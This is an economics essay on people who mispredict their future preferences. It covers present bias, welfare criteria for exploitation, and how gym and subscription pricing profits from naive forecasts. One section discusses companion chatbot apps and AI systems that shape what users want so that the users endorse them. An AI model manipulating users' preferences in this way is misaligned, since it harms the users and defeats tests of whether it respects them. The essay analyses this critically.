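# Exploiting or protecting people who mispredict their own future preferences

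## Planning for a future self who will want something else

Economists call a person's preferences time-inconsistent when the person ranks two future options one way in advance and the other way once the date arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) gives an example. On 1 February, virtually everyone would choose seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April over eight hours of it on 15 April. When 1 April arrives, most would put the job off and work the extra hour, although neither the job nor what they know about it has changed.

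Some people foresee that their preferences will change, and others do not. A seller who can predict a customer's behaviour better than the customer can may profit by writing an offer that looks cheap on the customer's forecast but turns out to be expensive. A seller, an employer or a piece of software could also use the same knowledge to help the customer avoid that expense. The analysis of both possibilities builds on a theory, begun in the 1950s, of how people plan when their later preferences will differ from their present ones.

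### Why plans come apart

The theory starts with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956), which considers a person who has a fixed stock of money to spend over a period of time and faces no uncertainty. The person weights satisfaction at each future date by how far off that date is. This weight changes every day as the date approaches, whereas any extra value placed on the date itself, such as valuing champagne more on one's birthday than on other days, stays the same.

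Today's best plan spreads the money so that the last pound spent at each date brings the same weighted satisfaction. A year later, every remaining date is a year closer, so every weight has changed. If the person then works out the best plan for the remaining money, it will match the old plan only if all the weights have changed in the same proportion. Strotz proved that this happens only under exponential discounting, the rule of compound interest, with weights λ(x) = kˣ, where x is the distance to the date and k is a constant.

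If k is 0.9, the weights on this year, next year and the year after are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the year after next counts for nine-tenths as much as next year. When next year arrives, the ratio is still nine-tenths, and the person keeps to the plan. If the weights are instead 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the person plans to spend the same amount in each of the next two years. A year later, the first of those years has a weight of 1 and the second still has a weight of 0.5, so the person spends more than they had planned.

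Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future in this way, and pointed to resolutions that always start next month. The United States Army offered recruits a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which suited men who wanted the security of the army but not right away. Car dealers advertised "no down payment and nothing due for two months".

People who do not recognise the conflict between their present and future preferences follow each plan until they next reconsider, then replace it; Strotz called them spendthrifts. People who do recognise it may bind themselves, like Odysseus at the mast. Strotz chose to take his academic salary in twelve instalments a year instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. He thought people do not bind themselves more often because tastes and opportunities may change in ways nobody can foresee. People who recognise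 the conflict but cannot bind themselves have one option left, which Strotz called consistent planning. They reject every plan they will not carry through and choose the best of the rest.

### Choosing backwards

Strotz made a mistake in his mathematics for consistent planning. His derivation lets the planner rearrange spending within a short interval but holds fixed the sum left over for afterwards, so it ignores how changing that sum would alter what the later self does. Tyson (2006), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, attributes the correction to Robert Pollak's 1968 paper *Consistent Planning*, which also seems to have introduced the terms "naive" and "sophisticated" to the field.

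The corrected method treats the person at each date as a separate player, or "self", who controls only that date's choice. The first step is to work out what the last self with a real choice would do with any sum it might inherit. The next is to work out what the self before it would choose, taking that response as given, and so on back to today. Selden and Wei (2015) define sophisticated choice this way in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*. Under naive choice, the person solves the whole problem using today's preferences, carries out the first step, and solves it again at the next date.

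Pollak found a case in which the two procedures give the same result, and Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, adapted it to three periods. In a numerical example, a person has £120, gets satisfaction log c from spending c, and gives every later period half the weight of the present one.

The naive person maximises log c₁ + ½ log c₂ + ½ log c₃. With log utility, the best split is proportional to the weights, so they plan to spend £60, £30 and £30. They spend the first £60. In the second period they have £60 left, but the weights on the last two periods are now 1 and ½, so they spend £40 and leave £20 for the third.

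The sophisticated person knows that the second self will divide any inheritance R two to one, and therefore maximises log c₁ + ½ log(⅔R) + ½ log(⅓R). Since log(⅔R) = log ⅔ + log R, and similarly for log(⅓R), the fractions add only constants, which don't affect the choice. That leaves log c₁ + log R, which is highest when the money is split equally between c₁ and R. So the sophisticated person also spends £60, then £40, then £20. Foresight changes only what they expect and what they would pay to lock in £30 and £30 for the last two periods.

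Donaldson and Selden conclude that an observer who sees spending of £60, £40 and £20 cannot tell which procedure produced it, or even whether preferences changed. A person with fixed preferences who weighted the three periods 3 to 2 to 1 would spend the same amounts. Selden and Wei show that such coincidences can occur without logarithmic utility. It may therefore be hard to tell from what people did whether they misjudged their future preferences, without evidence of what they predicted.

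Foresight does change spending when utility is not logarithmic, but not always in the same direction. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, study a standard family of utility functions with a parameter θ that measures how strongly a person resists uneven spending over time; the logarithm is θ = 1. Sophisticated people save a larger share of their wealth than naive ones when θ is above 1 and a smaller share when it is below. In the £120 example with θ = ½, the naive person spends £80 in the first period and the sophisticated person about £83. With θ = 2, the naive person spends roughly £49.70 and the sophisticated person £49.30. A saver who knows that the next self will overspend has a reason to leave less, since each pound saved does less good, and a reason to leave more, since too little will otherwise remain for the last period. Which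 reason is stronger depends on θ. This result no longer holds once wages are risky or people face limits on borrowing.

### Present bias and beliefs about it

Most later work uses a simpler set of weights, which Edmund Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson made popular in the 1990s:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ is the satisfaction a person feels in period t, and Uₜ is the total value they place, in that period, on present and future satisfaction. The factor δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and β multiplies satisfaction in every later period. The formula reduces to exponential discounting when β = 1. When β is below 1, the person has present bias, and a lower β means a stronger bias.

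β cancels out when people compare two future dates, which is why they plan sensibly in advance. On 1 February (setting δ = 1), the unpleasant job counts as 7β hours if done on 1 April and 8β if done later, so seven hours is the better choice. On 1 April, doing it that day counts as 7 hours and delaying it counts as 8β, so anyone whose β is below ⅞ will put it off. A person's long-run preference is what the formula gives when β is set to 1, or what they would choose for a future date with no immediate temptation.

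O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argue in *Present Bias* that a steep exponential discount rate cannot plausibly explain noticeable impatience from one day to the next. Someone who discounts exponentially and cares 1 per cent more about today than tomorrow must give a day one year away a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, or 0.026. Nobody cares forty times more about today than about a day next year, so such impatience points to present bias. Ericson and Laibson (2018) reported in *Intertemporal Choice* that researchers no longer asked whether the exponential model was accurate, only which model best explained the departures from it.

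The bias applies to satisfaction and effort at the time a person feels them, not directly to payments. The date of a payment may have little to do with when the person goes without something because of it.

A second number describes belief. Write β̂ for the present bias a person expects their future selves to have:

- A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and predicts their own behaviour correctly.
- A naive person has β̂ = 1. They feel the pull of the present today and expect to be free of it from tomorrow, so they assume that their later selves will carry out today's plan.
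- A partially naive person has β̂ somewhere between β and 1. They expect some trouble, and too little of it.

### Four Saturdays at the cinema

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) use an example to show how these beliefs affect behavior. A person who usually goes to the cinema every Saturday must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to them, in that order. Let β = ½ and δ = 1. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it, so only the missed film matters. Someone without present bias would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the film worth 3.

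On the first Saturday, the naive person compares a loss of 3 now with a loss of 5 next week, which counts as 2½ today. They go to the cinema and plan to write the report the next Saturday. By then the loss of 5 is immediate and the following week's loss of 8 counts as 4, so they go again. On the third Saturday, they compare a loss of 8 now with a loss of 13 that counts as 6½, and they put the report off once more. They have to write it on the last Saturday and miss the best film.

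The sophisticated person works back from the end. They can see that they would put the report off on the third Saturday, because 8 is more than 6½. If they skip the second Saturday, then, they will end up writing on the fourth. Since 5 is less than 6½, they will write on the second Saturday and miss the film worth 5. Knowing this, they can safely take the first Saturday off, because writing then would count as 3, against 2½ for waiting a week.

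In a different task, the person has a coupon for one film and no money for any other. The films on four successive Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The pleasure is immediate, and the person counts future pleasure at half its value. The naive person expects to wait for the film worth 13. They skip the first two films because half of 13 is more than 3 or 5, but on the third Saturday they give in because 8 now is more than 6½. The sophisticated person knows they would give in on the third Saturday. On the second, they would therefore compare 5 now with 4, half of 8, and go. Knowing this, on the first Saturday they compare 3 now with 2½, half of 5, and go to the worst film of the four.

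| | Film missed to write the report | Film seen with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 | 13 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 3 |
| Naive | 13 | 8 |

The same arithmetic covers partial naivety. The outcome depends mostly on what the person thinks they will do on the third Saturday, when they expect to compare 8 with 13 times their predicted bias, β̂. If β̂ is below 8/13, about 0.615, they expect to give in that day, and in both versions they act like the sophisticated person. If it is above 5/8, or 0.625, they expect not to give in on either the second or the third Saturday, and they act like the fully naive person. Between those values, the filmgoer still acts like the naive person, but the report-writer expects to put the report off on the second Saturday and write it on the third. Half of 8 is more than 3, so they write it at once. The true β is 0.5, so someone who is mostly right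 about themselves can still end up as badly off as someone who is fully naive.

Foresight saves the report-writer from a loss of 8 but leaves the filmgoer worse off by 5. When the unpleasant part comes first, expecting to behave well tomorrow gives a person an excuse to delay, and foresight removes it. When the pleasant part comes first, the same false optimism gives the person a reason to hold out, and foresight removes that too. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that the harm can be large even when the bias is slight. If no cost or reward exceeds some amount X, a naive person who faces immediate costs can lose nearly 2X however close β is to 1, because many small postponements add up. The sophisticated person's greatest possible loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. With immediate rewards, these results are reversed, and the sophisticated person can lose nearly 2X.

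I would not lean too hard on the unlucky filmgoer.

O'Donoghue and Rabin themselves suspect that a little uncertainty about one's own future behaviour might stop the unravelling, and the simple comparison breaks down when a person must do the task more than once. The filmgoer's trouble is also that they foresee their own behaviour but cannot commit to a different choice. If offered a binding ticket on the first Saturday for the film worth 8 or the one worth 13, they would take it. Still, the example shows that a bad outcome does not prove a bad forecast, because the person who sees the worst film made no forecasting error.

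Naivety can also lead people to results that they would reject whichever period they judged them from. Suppose a task brings a reward of 1 for no effort if done in the first period, a reward of 8 for an effort of 5 in the second, and no reward for an effort of 1 in the third. Rewards arrive later, and β is again ½. The naive person passes up the reward of 1 because the second period looks better, then finds the effort of 5 too much when it is due, and ends up making an effort of 1 for no reward. Sophisticated people sometimes choose a plainly inferior option too, but they do it knowingly, to avoid something worse.

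### Four errors that look alike

Knowing that someone abandoned a plan is not enough to tell why. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn in their 2015 review that economists are prone to attribute behaviour to present bias when it has other causes. People who keep buying snacks in small, expensive packets may be rationing themselves because they foresee overeating, or they may wrongly believe each time that they will not want many.

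Someone who signs up for a free month of a film service, plans to cancel on the last day, and is still paying in the spring may have underestimated their present bias. Cancelling takes ten tedious minutes, and on any given day, spending them now seems worse than spending them tomorrow. The person still wants to cancel and likes films no more than before. Only their preference about when to cancel changed, because once the last day arrived, they preferred to do it later.

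Accounts differ on whether that flip is a real change of preference. In Strotz's account it is, because today's self and tomorrow's self want different things. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, propose instead that preferences never change and that resisting temptation is unpleasant. A saver may always prefer having the money locked away to having it within reach and spending it, and prefer spending it to having it within reach and resisting. Both accounts fit the same choices, but on Gul and Pesendorfer's reading locking the money away makes the saver better off in every period, while on Strotz's it serves one self at the expense of another.

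Projection bias is a different mistake. The subscriber may have signed up in a frantic week, assumed they would have little appetite for films at the end of the month, and then found themselves on holiday with time to fill. Their taste really did change. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually foresee the direction of such changes and underestimate their size. If u(c, s) is the satisfaction from consuming c in state s (hungry, say, or rested), a person now in state s′ predicts

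ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

With α = 0 the prediction is correct, and with α = 1 the person expects their present tastes to last.

In an experiment that Loewenstein and his co-authors reanalyse, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later, at an hour when they could expect to be either hungry or full. Among those who were hungry when they chose, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy snack if they expected to be hungry when it arrived, and 42 per cent did if they expected to be full. Among those who had just eaten, the figures were 56 and 26 per cent. Both groups allowed for their future hunger, but how hungry they were when choosing also affected the choice. Present bias, the tendency to favour immediate pleasure, cannot easily explain that second effect, because the snack was a week away in every case.

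A month of nightly viewing may also have given the subscriber a habit. Habit formation means that past consumption alters present taste. Someone who foresaw this effect would start low and let their consumption rise, so the mistake lies in leaving it out of the plan, not in the habit itself. In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues, this mistake is projection bias in which the state s is the person's own past consumption. Their example is a stressed student who takes up smoking, intends to stop at graduation, and by then is addicted. As with hunger, the change of preference is real, but hunger comes and goes by itself, whereas the student's own smoking caused the addiction. A free month can therefore create the taste that the subscriber failed to predict.

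Finally, the subscriber may have forgotten. Their preference has not changed. They wanted to cancel when they signed up, and they would cancel on the last day if they thought of it, so a reminder that morning is all they need. Someone with present bias may read the same reminder, agree with it, and still put off cancelling until the next day, when it is too late.

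## Whose judgement decides that someone was exploited

The film service collects the same monthly fee whether its subscriber put off cancelling, misjudged a taste, formed a habit or simply forgot. It exploited the subscriber only if four conditions hold:

- The person's forecast of their own behaviour was wrong.
- The other party gained through that error.
- The gain would vanish if the person's forecast were right and the offer stayed the same.
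- The person ended up worse off by a stated standard.

Suppose a gym charges £40 a month for membership or £8 for a single visit. A new member joins because she expects to go eight times a month, which would cost £64 by the visit, but she goes only three times. Assume for simplicity that she would have gone three times however she paid, and that her visits cost the gym nothing. If she had predicted her visits correctly, she would have paid £24, so the gym earns £16 a month from her mistake. The other £24 is ordinary profit, because the gym would earn it even from a member who made no mistake.

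A mistaken prediction can lead someone to buy something she would have bought anyway. Another member might also expect to visit eight times and go only three, but still have wanted the membership if she had known, because it is easier to go when she doesn't have to pay at the door. The gym would keep her £40 even if she learned the truth, so it has not exploited her.

"Worse off" here means worse off than with a correct forecast, so a person can be worse off in this sense and still better off than with no gym at all. In *Digital addiction*, a brief for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year. They also report estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. The depth of the exploitation is the loss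 per naive person, relative to what a sophisticated person would get.

Deceiving customers about the product is a different wrong from exploiting their mispredictions about themselves. If the gym advertises a swimming pool it does not have, a member who correctly expects to visit three times a month still loses. Some practices combine the two. When a cancellation page is well hidden, a subscriber may misjudge both how long cancelling takes, which is a fact about the product, and when they will get round to it.

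Manipulation here means changing what a person wants. The gym expects to profit from its member's reluctance to exercise but does nothing to create it. A seller who gives away a month of films to build a habit is trying to change what the customer will want later. If the customer doesn't foresee this change, the seller may also be exploiting a wrong forecast.

None of the four conditions depends on what the other party knew or intended. Many firms run A/B tests, showing different versions of an offer to random groups of customers and keeping the version that earns most. That version may earn most because customers misjudge how soon they will cancel. The firm then profits from the error even if nobody there thought of it, and the customers lose as much as they would if the firm had planned it. Requiring intent would also give firms a reason not to find out why their best offer works.

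Intent still matters for blame and sometimes for the law. Allcott and colleagues write in one passage that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. In another, they write that the jury found the companies negligent in designing them and awarded $6 million. The second description doesn't imply intent, since a company can be negligent without meaning to addict anyone.

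### Taking one self's side, or nobody's

When a person's own preferences conflict, it is harder to say by what standard they are worse off. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) observe in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that economists who use the β and δ model to judge policies tend to choose between two standards. One is the long-run criterion, which judges outcomes by the person's long-run preference, on the premise that the extra weight on the present is an error.

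The naive report-writer from the previous section, who gives future payoffs half weight, writes the report on the last of the four Saturdays and misses the film worth 13. By the long-run criterion, this is 10 worse than writing it on the first Saturday and 5 worse than writing it on the third.

Bernheim and Rangel give reasons for and against letting the planner overrule the person who has to do the work. The planner's choice may deserve more trust because it is made at a distance from temptation. But distance may also lead people to over-intellectualise a pleasure that they appreciate properly only when it is in front of them, which favours the choice made on the day. Asking the person which choice to follow does not settle the matter, because they would have to answer in advance, and the dispute is about whether distance improves judgement.

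Defenders of the long-run criterion can point out that it sides with the view the person holds on every Saturday but one. On the first and second Saturdays, the report-writer thinks it better to write on the third than on the fourth, and on the fourth they wish they had written a week earlier. They prefer to wait only on the third Saturday itself. I would give that some weight but not decide by majority, since the self who disagrees also has the most to lose from being overruled.

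Bernheim and Rangel reach nearly the same standard by a different method. They set aside choices made in stages and count only those that settle everything at once. For an ordinary budget spread over time, the best plan is then the one the person would commit to in the first period. That plan gives extra weight to the first period and treats all later periods as the long-run criterion does, so the two standards hardly differ if the first period is a single day. Bernheim and Rangel assume that people foresee their later choices, but the result should also hold for naive people, because someone who settles everything at once has no later choices to foresee.

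The second common standard is the Pareto criterion, which gives the self at each date equal standing. An outcome is worse only if some self loses by it and none gains. Even by this lenient test, the naive report-writer, who writes on the fourth Saturday, does worse than the sophisticated one, who writes on the second. The delay raises the first self's loss from 2½ to 6½, the second's from 5 to 6½, the third's from 0 to 6½ and the fourth's from 0 to 13.

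The criterion does not rank the fourth Saturday against the third, however, because the third self gains 1½ by waiting. In most temptations, the self who gives in similarly benefits, so an outcome that every other self regrets can still pass the criterion.

Bernheim and Rangel point out an odder flaw. In the usual version of the test, each self cares only about its own date and later ones. Someone who saves everything for the last day of their life therefore passes, even if they have no present bias, because any earlier spending would leave the last self with less. Since nobody knows how later selves regard the past, Bernheim and Rangel count a plan as optimal only if it would be optimal whatever those selves felt about earlier consumption. For an ordinary budget, the plan that meets this standard is again the one the first self would commit to. The standard was meant to favour nobody, but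 it favours the first self because only that self's view is known in full.

Bernheim and Rangel rank options by what a person chooses, without claiming to know which preferences are the true ones. Under their criterion, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The date of the choice, the default and the wording can all affect what someone picks, but they treat these as circumstances of the choice rather than as part of the thing chosen. If the person picks x in some circumstances and y in others, neither is better. They prove that the resulting ranking is never circular, and that any ranking that settled more comparisons would contradict at least one of the person's choices.

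The price is that many comparisons get no answer. The sophisticated filmgoer of the previous section chose the film worth 3 while the film worth 13 was still available. That one choice is enough to stop the film worth 13 from counting as better. For people with present bias and perfect foresight, Bernheim and Rangel show that a plan c is better than a plan d exactly when

u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + … > u(d₁) + βδu(d₂) + βδ²u(d₃) + …

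where consuming nothing gives a satisfaction of zero. The left side applies β again for every period of delay, while the right side applies it once. With β = ½ and δ = 1, the film worth 13 counts as about 1.6 on the left, against 3 on the right for the film available today. Even a mild bias has large effects when the periods are short. If β is 0.95 and each period is a day, a benefit 30 days away keeps about a fifth of its weight, and a benefit a year away keeps less than a hundred-millionth. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may then settle questions about brief procrastination but not about retirement.

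Bernheim and Rangel narrow the gap by leaving out choices that rest on a mistake about the available options, where there is independent evidence of the mistake. For example, when American visitors to Britain look left and step into traffic coming from the right, their choice doesn't show that they like danger. Bernheim and Rangel count wrong forecasts of a choice's consequences as mistakes of this kind, so they would leave out the gym member's decision to join, because she thought she was buying eight visits and was buying three. If she never knowingly pays £40 for three visits when she could pay £24, she is worse off.

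Her choices to spend evenings on the sofa still count, because she knows what she is giving up, and Bernheim and Rangel's idea of a mistake covers misunderstanding, not temptation. They do argue for setting aside some tempted choices about addictive drugs. Citing neuroscience, they argue that repeated use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards whenever cues associated with the drug are present. No such evidence supports setting aside a choice to stay home, so whether the member should have gone more often remains open.

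Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, rejects the idea of a contest between selves. In his account, a person regards whatever preferences they will later act on as their own, including ones they cannot predict or would not now choose. He argues that everyone can accept opportunity as a basis for public policy, meaning that at each choice people can get what they then want and are willing to pay for. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he modelled an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from nonrational consumers, and found that the economy meets this standard in equilibrium. The gym member could have paid by the visit but did not, so by Sugden's standard the £16 is not evidence that she is worse off.

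Sugden's critic Christian Schubert objected that people may have good reason to restrict their own later choices, for example to guard against passing emotions. Sugden's formal analysis gives no value to an opportunity to do so. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden replies that accepting one's future preferences only means leaving future decisions to one's future self, who can still stop and deliberate. He adds that a competitive market will sell people a way out of a constraint as readily as the constraint itself, so self-constraint may work only if the law forbids some voluntary deals. He concedes that some people would choose to have others constrain them, for instance against impulses to consume harmful and addictive products. He accepts that his criterion may need amending for such cases, but thinks they are exceptions.

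That reply does not help naive people. They expect no trouble from their later selves, so they will not ask for constraints, and we would expect few such requests if naivety were widespread. *Taking psychology seriously*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, makes the broader complaint that Sugden's criterion draws too little on psychology.

For losses from present bias, the long-run criterion seems the most useful of these standards, as long as whoever applies it admits to overruling the self who gave in. The choice of standard often matters less than the dispute suggests. The gym member, for example, lost £16 and got nothing for it, and all her selves would rather have the money. The long-run criterion, the Pareto criterion and Bernheim and Rangel's approach all count her as worse off, and only Sugden's does not.

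### When the preference itself has changed

Suppose someone joins a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, intending to try it for a week. A year later they talk to it every day and are glad they do. If they would still choose to use it less next month, but give in each evening, this is present bias again. But if they would choose daily use for next month and next year too, setting β to 1 changes nothing, because present bias explains neither their original preference nor their current one. Their long-run preference has changed, and the old and new preferences conflict even about dates far in the future.

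The Pareto criterion gives no ranking, since the earlier self loses and the later self gains. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude the decision to join because it rested on a wrong forecast. That still leaves a well-informed user who keeps choosing the app and an earlier self who might have refused it if told what would happen. If the earlier self would have refused, the company's gain depended on the error, but there is no agreement on whether the user lost anything.

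In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper about AI systems that alter what their users want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose judging such a history partly by whether the person endorses it at the end. The companion user does endorse it, but the app helped form the preference behind that endorsement. Kanwal and Tran argue that testing whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect their users from systems that win compliance by shaping what users want, so they add other requirements, including limits on manipulation.

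Staying neutral is also hard. Kanwal and Tran discuss a test proposed by Carroll and colleagues, which allows an AI system to follow a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences under consideration. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect the test would often recommend it.

Unlike the companion user, the young Russian nobleman in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) foresees the change in himself. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes the story. The nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years and, as a socialist, means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her to regard a husband without these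 ideals as someone else. When his ideals do fade and he asks her to let him revoke the document, she refuses.

His forecast was right, so nobody exploited him in the sense used here, whoever ended up with the land. But we can't tell from his forecast which of the two men should get his way.

Parfit thinks the wife is right. In his view, being the same person over time consists in overlapping chains of psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, we may speak of a new self, and only the self who received her promise could release her from it. Beck objects that, by the same reasoning, one self cannot bind another by a promise, yet the young man signs away land that his older self will inherit. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her promise may no longer bind her. The older man also keeps many of his memories and character traits, so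 perhaps he has some right to release her.

A defender of Parfit might answer that the document is a gift arranged in advance, not a promise made on the older man's behalf. But this answer assumes the young man was entitled to give the land away, which Beck disputes.

The standards that worked for the gym member fail here. Neither man is acting on a passing temptation, so there is no present bias to discard. The gift benefits one and harms the other. Both know what they are choosing, so there is no mistaken choice to leave out. Sugden's criterion favours the older man because it puts no value on restricting one's later options, but only by assuming that people accept their future preferences as their own, which the young man expressly refuses to do.

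A present-biased person's selves share a long-run preference and disagree only about whatever is immediate. The Russian's two selves share no such preference, and neither do the companion user's. Anyone who says that the app company exploited its user should therefore say which self they are siding with. Manipulation may be the better charge, because it depends on how the company changed the user's preference, which one can investigate without deciding which preference was right.

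### Choosing in advance

For products that people use every day, Allcott and colleagues use the long-run preference to test whether a feature is addictive or merely engaging. A feature is addictive if users would rather not have it when they choose in advance, even though they use it in the moment. It is merely engaging if it entertains them in a way that makes them want to allow themselves more in future. Both kinds of feature can increase the time people spend, so total usage doesn't distinguish them. A video service might distinguish them by letting people decide on Sunday whether videos will play automatically during the coming week, and counting how many switch the feature off.

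The test works well for people who know how a feature will affect them. Suppose a user values the convenience of automatic play at 1, and each extra hour of watching harms them by 2, judged by their own long-run preference. They expect the feature to add a quarter of an hour a week, but it adds three hours. Choosing in advance, they keep it because the benefit of 1 exceeds the expected harm of ½, although the actual harm is 6. The feature therefore counts as merely engaging under the test, and the more naive users are, the more often harmful features will pass.

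Allcott and colleagues report that participants in their experiment consistently underestimated their future use of social media. They also suggest that adolescents may not yet have well-formed long-run preferences about it, in which case choices they make in advance would reveal little about what they want in the long run.

One remedy is to give users the forecast before asking whether they want automatic play. The service could tell them that it adds about three hours of viewing a week for people with their viewing history. Their answer would then better indicate what they would choose with a correct forecast, which the definition of exploitation requires us to know. This would not be foolproof, since people may believe the figure is right for others but not for themselves.

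Allcott and colleagues describe a social problem that better forecasts would not solve. Some people would prefer that a platform not exist but stay on it because they risk exclusion if they are the only ones to leave. They would keep their own accounts even if they chose in advance, although they might vote to close the platform for everyone.

The companion app user, if asked today, would choose to still have the app next month, but they might have refused it if asked before they joined. This differs from a case of present bias alone, where people give much the same answer however far in advance they are asked, as long as the temptation is not yet immediate. If the user's preference itself has changed, their answer depends on whether they are asked before or after the change.

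## How a contract turns a wrong forecast into profit

The gym in the previous section earned £16 a month from one member's mistake, although it had not designed its prices to do so. A gym that can predict its members' visits could set prices to profit from their mistakes, and in 2004 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier worked out which prices it would choose. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006), which extends their work, describes their model. A single firm charges a fixed fee and a price per use, and it knows both how present-biased its customer is and how present-biased she thinks she is.

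### A fee to join and a price at the door

The customer decides whether to join the gym before she knows how much effort, c, a visit will take. She learns c on the day, then decides whether to go. The benefit, b, comes later. Let L be the membership fee, p the price of a visit and a the gym's cost per visit. Suppose that δ = 1 and that she feels the price of a visit on the day she pays it.

- When she joins, she would like to go whenever c is below b − p, because the benefit and the effort are both in the future and β cancels out.
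- On the day, she goes only if c is below βb − p.
- When she joins, she expects to go whenever c is below β̂b − p.

As an example, suppose there is a single day on which she might go. Going gives her a benefit of 0.6 and costs the gym 0.3, and β = 0.5. The effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that it falls below 0.3 is 0.3. If she doesn't join, she gets 0.

Judged by her long-run preference and counting the gym's cost of 0.3, a visit is worth making if the effort is below 0.3. If the gym charged that cost at the door, she would never go, because she would value the 0.6 benefit at only half, which is the same as the price. If visits are free, she goes whenever the effort is below 0.3, which is exactly when a visit is worth making.

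A sophisticated customer foresees this. She will go with probability 0.3, at an average effort of 0.15, so membership is worth 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.15) = 0.135 to her. The gym can charge at most 0.135, because joining must look at least as good to her as refusing (the participation constraint). It spends 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on her visits and keeps 0.045.

A fully naive customer expects to go whenever the effort is below 0.6. She therefore expects to go with probability 0.6, at an average effort of 0.3, and pays a fee equal to the value she expects from this, 0.18. She actually goes with probability 0.3, like the sophisticated customer, and gets a value of 0.135.

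| | Sophisticated | Fully naive |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a visit | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a visit, as she expects | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a visit, in fact | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Membership fee | 0.135 | 0.18 |
| Gym's profit | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Member's gain | 0 | −0.045 |

The gym chooses a price of zero in both cases, but for different reasons. If it raised the price to 0.01, it would collect about 0.003 at the door and save about 0.003 because the member would come slightly less often. But either member would pay about 0.006 less to join, so the gym would gain nothing. For the sophisticated member, about 0.003 of that reduction is because her visits would cost more, and about 0.003 is because she would lose some visits that she wants her future self to make. The naive member would pay less only because she expects to pay the charge twice as often as she will.

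With effort spread evenly in this way, the best price for any degree of naivety is

p = a − (1 − β̂)b − (β̂ − β)b = a − (1 − β)b

The first subtraction is a discount for the bias she foresees, and the second for the bias she doesn't. Their sum does not depend on β̂. When effort follows some other pattern, sophisticated and naive customers may face different prices, but both prices stay below cost. So, as Eliaz and Spiegler observe, the same kind of pricing is a commitment device for sophisticated customers and a way to exploit naive ones.

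Free visits let the gym charge a high fee, but the naive member would lose just as much without them. If the gym charged 0.3 a visit, she would pay a fee of 0.045 because she expected to go with probability 0.3, but she would never go. Her loss would be 0.045, the same as with free visits. Free visits do get her some worthwhile exercise, but the gym takes its whole value through the fee. A rule requiring the gym to sell visits at cost would therefore not help her.

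The survey *Behavioral Contract Theory* describes exploitative contracting as the use of contracts designed mainly to take advantage of mistakes. It's hard to say whether this contract qualifies, because the gym would choose the same visit price for someone who makes no mistake. The contract does meet the four conditions set out earlier, because a naive member who learned the truth would refuse to pay 0.18 for something worth 0.135.

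### Pleasure first, and fees later

DellaVigna and Malmendier call exercise an investment good because the effort comes before the benefit. With a leisure good, such as gambling or credit card spending, the pleasure comes first and the drawbacks follow. The bias leads people to use leisure goods too much, and firms set the price above cost.

Suppose an evening at a casino gives a pleasure equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, causes later harm of 0.2 in regret and unpaid bills, and costs the casino 0.3 to provide. With β = 0.5, the visitor ignores half of the later harm, and the casino's best price per visit is 0.4, which is its cost of 0.3 plus the 0.1 of harm she ignores. A sophisticated visitor welcomes the extra 0.1 because it keeps her away on evenings she would regret. A naive visitor expects to come with probability 0.4 but comes with probability 0.5, and the casino makes a profit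 of 0.1 on each visit she didn't foresee. It also charges her 0.08 to join, against 0.075 for the sophisticated visitor. Her loss is only 0.005, much less than the gym member's, because the later harm is small.

DellaVigna and Malmendier also found that firms selling either kind of good would delay charges and make cancelling a nuisance. Suppose a subscriber thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will still be paying after the first month, and the firm knows that the chance is 80 per cent. If the firm cuts its joining fee by £2 and adds £10 to the later fee, the offer looks no worse to her, since 20 per cent of £10 is £2. The firm gives up £2 and expects to collect £8 more in later fees.

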